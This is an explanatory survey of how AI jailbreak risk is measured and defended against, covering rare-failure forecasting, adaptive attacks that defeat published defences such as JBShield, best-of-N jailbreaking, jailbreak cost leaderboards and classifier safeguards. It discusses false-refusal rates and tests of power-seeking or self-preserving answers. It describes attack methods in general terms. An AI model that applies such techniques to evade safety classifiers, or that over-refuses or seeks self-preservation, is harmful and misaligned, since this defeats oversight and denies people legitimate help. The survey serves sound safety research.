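If m equals n, this is about one half. After a million clean turns, the chance that the next million will all be clean is therefore only about even, and 99% confidence in the next million requires about 99 million clean turns. To be confident about many more turns than were tested, the assessor needs strong evidence from another source, such as knowledge of how the system works. Such evidence is hard to get for language models, because safety training doesn't determine the internal structure that produces a refusal.

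### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test can yield more information if it measures how likely each query is to produce a failure. Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on these probabilities, which they estimate either by sampling many responses or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular text. A query with a failure probability of 0.001 would nearly always pass a single trial, but estimating that probability reveals the risk.

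Jones and colleagues then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the threshold such that only one query in n has a higher probability of producing the output. They found that −ln Q(n) often shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose Q(100) is 0.0001 and Q(1,000) is 0.001. Then −ln Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of about 0.75. If the trend holds, −ln Q falls to 3.9 at n = 100,000, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should have about a 2% chance of producing the output. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test set. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts this pattern for many distributions but not all.

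To test the method, the researchers had a Claude model write queries asking for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability for any single query among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

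Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes little compute but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses and counted any that contained a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

Jones and colleagues also tested a case without hostile queries, using 100,000 generated sets of standing instructions of the kind a business gives its assistant. They measured how likely each set was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. They caution that these answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended use.

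The experiments extended the forecast by a factor of at most about 1,000, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect that the method could do this, but they couldn't check, because measuring the true rate would take a billion queries.

### Estimating events too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often a model's most probable next token would be a particular target, given inputs drawn from a specified distribution. The probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and they tried to estimate them with only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost always find no case and give an estimate of zero.

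One method tested, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the target output is more common, then corrects for the alteration. If p(x) is an input's original probability and q(x) its altered one, each sampled input that produces the target output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For example, one that the alteration makes 100,000 times as common counts as 1/100,000. The estimate is right on average, but a particular run may still return zero if it misses the inputs that produce the target output.

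Their other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't require finding a triggering input. In its main version, the researcher runs the model on ordinary inputs and records its internal activity just before it chooses a token. The researcher then splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many of the combinations would produce the target. This turns 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The count is reliable only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be.

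Wu and Hilton tested these methods on three very small models, with one, two and four layers. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. Their measure of error, for a true probability p and an estimate s, was

p/s − ln(p/s) − 1

An exact estimate scores zero, one ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Importance sampling had the lowest error. Activation extrapolation was less accurate but beat ordinary sampling.

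These scores somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy. The error is infinite when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in a real application. They designed a measure that stays finite at zero, and found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs, while activation extrapolation tends to overestimate their probabilities.

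Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that estimates a rare event's probability by multiplying the chances of successive stages. For example, six stages with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in a million. Their method was less biased than activation extrapolation, but activation extrapolation could still score better when they penalized underestimates heavily. They too used very small models and single-token outputs. A commercial model's dangerous outputs are whole answers or sequences of actions, and neither paper provides a practical way to estimate their probability.

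Wu and Hilton still consider activation extrapolation promising because some failures may be easier to estimate than to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a random-looking string computed from its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate how often that hash would occur by treating the hashes as random.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

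All these estimates depend on a distribution of inputs, and an attacker does not have to follow it. Suppose a researcher uses importance sampling to estimate that a failure occurs once in 100 million ordinary inputs. To do this, the researcher had to find inputs that cause the failure, and an attacker who finds them can send one immediately. Wu and Hilton adapted one of their samplers from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

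Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that later queries, including hostile ones, will come from the same source as the test queries. If somebody publishes a new jailbreak after the test, users will start sending queries unlike those in the test set.

In principle, a tester could choose a distribution broad enough to include anything an attacker might send, as Wu and Hilton suggest for detecting models that behave well only during training. The probabilities would then be extremely small. The models in their experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so if every token were equally likely, a particular 20-token jailbreak would have a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. Many jailbreaks might work, but their total probability could still be far below that of the one-in-a-billion events on which Wu and Hilton tested their methods.

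## Automated attacks on safety-trained models

An attacker can automate the search for inputs that make a model produce a disallowed output. A program sends the model an input, scores the response by how close it comes to that output, and uses the score to choose the next input. It repeats this until an input works or the budget runs out.

Attack programs differ mainly in how they generate new texts to try. Some use the target model's parameters to calculate which small changes to the text would make a compliant answer more probable. Others use a second language model, either prompting it to vary the most successful texts so far or training it by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. The second kind doesn't need access to the target's parameters, so it can also work against commercial models.

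Much of the current research dates from 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program used open-weight models to find strings of text that made a model comply when added to a harmful request, and some of the strings also worked on commercial models. The strings were mostly gibberish and took a lot of computation to find. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program makes 500 rounds of 512 queries, 256,000 in all, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Newer programs often produce ordinary prose, which is harder to filter out, and researchers now adapt them to the particular defence around a model.

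### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

Designers often test a new defence on published attacks. A defence that blocks all of them may have learned to recognise only those attacks. A real attacker can study the defence and write a new attack, so a convincing test needs adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Cryptographers have similarly assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how the system works.

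Fixed test sets are still common because they take few resources to run and make models easy to compare. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a secret selection of attacks from the published literature. The secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but the attacks still don't adapt to the model being tested.

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, re-tested 12 published defences. For each one, they chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed and gave it plenty of computing power. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

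Two of the defences add text to the prompt to keep the model on its user's task. Success rates for a benchmark's fixed attacks were as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Training on known attacks did no better. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, went from a reported 2% to 96%, and the attack on another training method, Circuit Breakers, succeeded on every request in the benchmark. Separate detectors also failed, though one held the success rate to 71%.

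A defence called MELON relies partly on a hidden test prompt that the attacker isn't supposed to know. Secrecy helped, but far less than a defender would need, because the attack succeeded 76% of the time even without knowledge of the defence, compared with 95% with it.

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one on its original benchmark. Most of the 12 defend against prompt injection, although the two aimed mainly at jailbreaks were also broken. The researchers also didn't try to measure how hard each defence is to break. They count a defence as broken even if the attack needs a day on a cluster of processors. That is the right standard for a claim of robustness, but it doesn't establish what a casual attacker could do.

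A defence that survives an automated search may still be weak. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human red-teaming contest collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in an evaluation can never prove it robust.

### JBShield and its proposed replacement

Even an adaptive test can mislead if the defence's own designers run it. JBShield checks a model's internal activity for two signals, one associated with harmful subjects and the other with jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its designers tested it on the small open-weight model Llama 3 8B against attacks modified to weaken the first signal, and reported an attack success rate of 0%.

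*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) presents a stronger adaptive attack. Because JBShield requires both signals, an attacker has to suppress only one. The attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations on the same model, and 53.4% of the time in the best one. Against the full version of JBShield, which also tries to counteract the jailbreak, it succeeded up to 30.7% of the time.

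They then proposed a replacement that examines more of the model's activity. Earlier research had linked refusal to a particular direction in that activity. The new defence measures how closely the activity aligns with this direction at several layers of the model and several positions in the text, which gives a list x of 15 numbers for each prompt. It flags prompts whose numbers form an unusual combination, using a measure called the Mahalanobis distance:

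D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the average list for a reference group of prompts, and Σ describes how much the 15 numbers vary and how they vary together. A prompt can have a large D even if each of its numbers is normal by itself. For example, a height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg are each fairly ordinary, but very few people have both.

The replacement separated the attack prompts from legitimate ones almost perfectly. When Derya and Sunar attacked it with full knowledge of its design, their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. They suggest that the attacker now has two conflicting goals, suppressing the refusal activity and keeping its pattern normal.

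This improves on JBShield in their tests, but JBShield also looked strong when its designers attacked it. Other researchers have defeated detectors that apply the same distance measure to raw internal activity. The 7% figure needs independent confirmation.

The attack on JBShield also requires the model's parameters. Someone who has them can run the model without JBShield, so the attack matters mainly where a company offers an open-weight model behind such a defence. An attacker could develop the attack on their own copy of the model and use it against the company's version.

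### How success grows with the number of attempts

Persistence can succeed even without a clever search. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues sent many randomly altered versions of each harmful request. With 10,000 versions per request, they obtained at least one disallowed answer for 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now obsolete, but the way success grew is still instructive. The researchers found that the attack success rate after n attempts, written ASR(n), roughly followed a power law:

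−ln ASR(n) = a · n⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b depend on the model and the attack. Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures using an equation of the same form, but with the number of different queries in place of the number of attempts.

The table compares this law with the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, in an invented example. Both start from a 1% success rate, and under the law, −ln ASR halves with every tenfold increase in attempts.

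| Attempts per request | Independent attempts, same p for every request | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 56% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 75% |

The power law rises more slowly as the number of attempts n grows because requests differ in difficulty. If the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across requests, the average chance that all n attempts fail is 1/(n + 1). All of the first 99 attempts would then fail on 1% of requests, compared with practically none if p were 0.5 for every request.

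Under the fitted law, the attack success rate never levels off below 100%, but that follows from the chosen equation. Some requests may never work, and only more attempts could reveal this. Persistence still matters for newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in a tracker run by Gray Swan, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

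### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated what such a search costs against leading commercial models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) divided known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which allow more than 100 million valid combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. The tests used several hundred thousand prompts, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

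The prompts included 72 requests for help with attacks in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain, then tried the promising ones on 24 others, and used all 72 only for those that still worked. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the requests in one domain.

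| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The first two prices are the cost of the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, and many of those found may be variations on the same idea, so Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate:

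cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (1/r) × d

Here c is the price of one request, and s is the share of combinations that pass a first test of 8 requests. Those that pass get a longer test of their reliability, which brings the total to 103 requests each. r is the average probability that a combination passes both tests, so an attacker who picks combinations at random needs to try about 1/r of them to find one that works. The factor d raises the estimate when the successful combinations are near-duplicates. By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in four of the domains, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581.

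Random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models in the fifth domain, biology. According to FAR.AI's announcement, a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every domain, but the technical report contradicts this.

For the two models on which no combination worked, r is unknown, so the researchers used the 95% upper bound for zero successes, which is about three expected successes in the whole pool. The resulting price of about $14,200 depends on how much they tested, and would have been about twice as high if they had tried twice as many combinations without success. It also applies only to this search method, and another might be cheaper.

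FAR.AI warns that its prices assume the attacker has its tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. It also warns that all the attacks were static, meaning that none changed in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out programs that adapt their attacks because they cost too much to run on such a scale, although they can be especially effective against well-defended models. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the static attacks, but the UK AI Security Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks for it, though with extra information and by a different definition of "universal".

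The automated judge is another source of uncertainty. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes. In biology it missed a third of real jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The judge can't have missed a third of the successes of every jailbreak, since ten of the expert combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than it looks. The judge's mistakes are less likely to explain the good results of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because human reviewers found no jailbreaks among 200 randomly chosen responses from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

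FAR.AI uses these tests to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks reliably obtains dangerous help in the five domains. Meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, but failing it means the developer hasn't matched defences already in use elsewhere. The leaderboard's best-supported finding is that models differ greatly in how well they resist the same attacks. This suggests that much of the weakness of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from their developers' choices rather than from limits that apply to every language model. But an attacker stopped by one company can try another company's model.

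Such results go out of date quickly. In August 2026, the security vendor F5 (2026) also ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its own security measure, but a later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* places Grok 4.7 third. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Rankings that depend on the test

The measured safety gap between two models can depend on how their responses are judged. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven small open-weight models. When they used a simple rule that looked for refusal phrases, attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time on Llama 3 8B and 40.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. When a language model judged the content instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. Much of the original gap arose because the rule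 recognised refusals with straight apostrophes but not curly ones, so it counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals as successful attacks. Neither method had been checked against human labels, so the second pair of rates may be wrong too.

The ranking can also change when attackers continue a conversation after a refusal. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's test of 15 commercial models. Anthropic's models did best against single prompts, with attack success rates in the low single digits, but the rates rose to between 11% and 16% in longer conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single prompts but best in conversations, where about 8% of attacks succeeded. Conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time with its reasoning mode off and roughly half as often with it on.

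Businesses usually give a model standing instructions about its role and tone, and these can change how often attacks succeed even if they have nothing to do with safety. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks on seven small open-weight models that had no such instructions, then tried the same attacks on them again after telling them to adopt various personalities. One attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%, while another's on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%.

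No personality was consistently safer. Telling Llama 2 7B to be conscientious raised one attack's success rate by 56 percentage points but had little or no effect on two others. When Park and colleagues sent the harmful requests without an attack, every model refused them under every personality, so an ordinary refusal test would not have revealed the problem. Nobody knows whether large commercial models vary as much, but a business that adds its own instructions to a model can't assume that the developer's published rate still applies.

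### Whether jailbroken answers are still competent

A successful jailbreak may produce a poor answer. Some attacks make the model read and write in code or keep up an elaborate role, which can interfere with the task. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the "jailbreak tax". FAR.AI's judge checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so FAR.AI's success rates don't account for this loss.

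In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study at Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy Claude models lose when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks to questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly in biology, and expressed each loss as a share of the model's normal accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% correct is a loss of 25%. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, while Opus 4.6, using as much reasoning as it could, lost only 7.7%, partly because stronger models are better at decoding disguised questions. Opus 4.6 lost just 2% under one automated attack developed to get past classifiers.

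The loss was larger on questions that require reasoning than on those that mainly require recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety restrictions lost 40% under some of the jailbreaks. Multiple-choice questions may therefore understate the loss on long, practical work. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss as protection, because it shrinks as models improve.

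The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale that takes the quality of the result into account. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scale rates jailbreaks for cyber misuse from zero to three on each of four measures: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task the jailbreak covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The gain in capability matters most. A jailbreak scores zero on that measure if it offers nothing beyond what existing tools can do, and three if it gives the attacker roughly the abilities of an unrestricted model.

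## Classifiers around the model, and the useful requests they block

The two models that withstood FAR.AI's search, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both run behind classifiers that can block a response. A classifier has a simpler task than the model it protects, because it only has to detect whether a text is forbidden. Developers can train it for that task alone and replace it without retraining the model. But classifiers also block some requests that the policy permits, and these false refusals limit how strict developers can make the classifiers. In June 2026, a dispute over what one classifier should have blocked took Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks.

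### From a written list to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its classifiers. The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not get help with in one domain. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A classifier trained without the permitted entries blocks too many harmless requests.

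A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Each example comes from a known category, so it already has a label. Other programs translate and paraphrase the examples or combine them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier learns to recognise a subject in unfamiliar wording. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless text and trains the classifier, which is also a language model, to predict the labels. When a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new training data.

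The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's request. The other read the answer while the model was still writing it, because users expect text to appear at once. After each token, this output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate exceeded a threshold. Training minimised

L = λ · L_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

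Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and pₜ is the estimate after t tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln pₜ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. An estimate of 0.9 adds only about 0.1 to the loss if the answer is harmful, but 2.3 if it is harmless. The term L_text, with weight λ, keeps the classifier good at predicting ordinary text, which helps prevent it from fitting the examples too closely.

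In use, a single estimate above the threshold permanently ends the answer, so Anthropic gradually changed pₜ during training from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far.

### What the bounty hunters found

Anthropic tested an early version through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes rewarding people who find security flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that obtained answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

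None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report had more than five answers, and the most successful participant had six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. Many of the best reports exploited the automatic grading, for example with long answers that mentioned many expected points but gave little useful help. The testers also found a fault in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

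The system that provided this protection also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any business to accept. Anthropic then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and built new classifiers from a smaller model. In an automated test on chemical weapons, the new version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and needed 23.7% more computing. The bounty hunters never attacked this version, so the thousands of hours of human testing apply only to the earlier one, with its much higher refusal rate.

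Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random sample of the bounty hunters' prompts to compare the layers. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on the safety-trained one. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The rate without safeguards was only 16% because many testers, trying to get past the classifiers, had changed their questions so much that even an unrestricted model no longer gave a harmful answer.

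Partial protection may be enough against projects with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting all ten answers for a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a similar model. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker who can find the missing answers elsewhere would do much better.

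### How a small error rate blocks many useful requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will stop about 10 harmful requests and block about 1,000 harmless ones. The classifier is right about 99.9% of all requests, yet only about 1% of those it blocks are harmful. In general, the harmful share of blocked requests is

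πc / [πc + (1 − π)f]

where π is the harmful share of all requests, c is the share of harmful requests caught, and f is the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged. For half of the blocks to be correct in this example, f would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

A developer can catch more harmful requests by lowering the score at which the classifier blocks a request, but this also causes more false refusals. Suppose the lower threshold catches 99.9% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In each million requests, it stops 0.09 more harmful requests on average but blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 100,000 extra false refusals for each extra harmful request stopped. A developer might accept this rate to keep people from getting help with a pandemic virus, but surely not to prevent insults.

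False refusals also mostly affect people who work on subjects close to the forbidden one. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. If 1% of requests are about chemistry and all the false refusals are among them, an overall false refusal rate of 0.05% means that one in 20 harmless chemistry requests is refused.

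A test that counts only blocked attacks can't distinguish an accurate classifier from one that blocks nearly everything. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark with more than 1,000 hostile prompts on national security and public safety, therefore pairs each prompt with a harmless request and reports errors on both.

### Reading the model's internal activity

In later tests, Anthropic found two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could split a forbidden request into pieces that looked harmless, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the request. These attacks made the model less competent, some much more than others. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%.

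Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. Glukhov and colleagues' theorem on encoded text doesn't cover this kind of classifier.

The exchange classifier increased the cost of classification by half, so the researchers put a cheaper one in front of it. If the cheap classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the accurate one costs c₂, and the cheap one passes on a share s of the traffic, the average cost is

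c₁ + s · c₂

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the accurate second one and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. Average compute per exchange was therefore about 43% of what running the accurate classifier on everything would have used. The first classifier's false alarms did little damage because they only triggered the second check.

In the final system, the cheap classifier is a linear probe, a formula applied to numbers that the protected model computes anyway. At each token, it calculates

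z = w · a + b

Here a is a list of numbers describing the model's internal activity, and w and b are values learned in training. A high z suggests harmful content. Running even a small separate language model takes thousands of times more computing than this calculation.

Training a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may have the same innocent opening as a harmless one, and ordinary training would then push the probe towards a 50% estimate for that opening. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's error in proportion to e raised to its average score. An error at a position with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one at −4. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for rating the opening as harmless, but penalizes it heavily for a confident false alarm.

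The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination was more robust than either alone. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so the probe could make up for some of the classifier's mistakes.

Participants in Anthropic's bounty program attacked four systems, this time trying to get answers to eight questions. The table counts the jailbreaks that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

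| System | Relative computing cost | Jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the oldest and newest systems were equally easy to break, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the newest about one time in seven. The systems also protected different models, and the rewards and questions changed between tests.

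Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. At 0.05%, the final system still refuses 500 requests per million, though some of those refusals will have been correct.

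In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, no bounty hunter found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions at half detail. Bounty hunters had also failed to find one for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that got past leading classifiers.

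### Layers that miss the same cases

OpenAI protects GPT-5.6 in a similar way. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model trained to reason about safety compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In the two larger models, Sol and Terra, other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether it may continue.

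OpenAI reports that its monitoring caught 94.8% of biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult, high-risk set. In cybersecurity, the check on prompts caught 74.9% and the check on generated text caught 79.8%. If the two checks had failed independently, together they would have missed about 5% of cases. They missed 19.4%, so each check missed most of the cases that the other missed.

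Retraining the model itself also shifts the balance between caution and usefulness. In a test on advanced biology, GPT-5.5 refused 8.3% of harmless requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1%. Unsafe answers to the most severe requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. These figures are for the models without their classifiers, which may catch some of the additional unsafe answers.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak found barely reduced the model's ability. The model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it solved none, though that result applies only to this attack.

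Businesses that run open-weight models have to add their own filters. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025, published in the 2026 Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics) tested such filters as part of a whole pipeline. An attack counted as successful only if the request passed the input filter, the model gave a harmful answer and that answer passed the output filter. The tests used 417 harmful requests, ten published attacks and seven older models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o.

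Nearly every attack technique could be detected by at least one filter, so studies of unfiltered models probably overstated how well the attacks work in practice. But the filters differed greatly. One attack succeeded on 98% of requests to an unfiltered model, Mistral 7B. Meta's Llama Guard missed it on 13% of the requests, OpenAI's moderation filter on 37%, and a filter called InjecGuard on 57%.

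An operator can't know in advance which filter will catch the next attack. The operator could run several and block any request that one of them flags, but their false refusals would add up. If six filters each wrongly flagged a different 1% of requests, 6% would be wrongly blocked. Published attacks are also an easier test than attacks designed by someone who studies the filter, as Nasr and colleagues showed.

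### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safeguards had to prevent people from using the most dangerous of these abilities.

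On 12 June, the US government placed both models under export controls, which required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The terms of the order suggest that the government feared foreign users could access the underlying model's cyber capabilities.

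Anthropic replied that the report had revealed no such capabilities. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. These results are good evidence that the reported outputs gave an attacker little new help, though they come from the company with the most to lose. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have obtained. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the case an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak" but argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains are still dangerous.

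Katie Moussouris, a security specialist known for her work on bug bounty programmes, had a more basic objection. Repairing code is legitimate defence, so in her view a model that helps with it does work that defenders need.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon had reported. It says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

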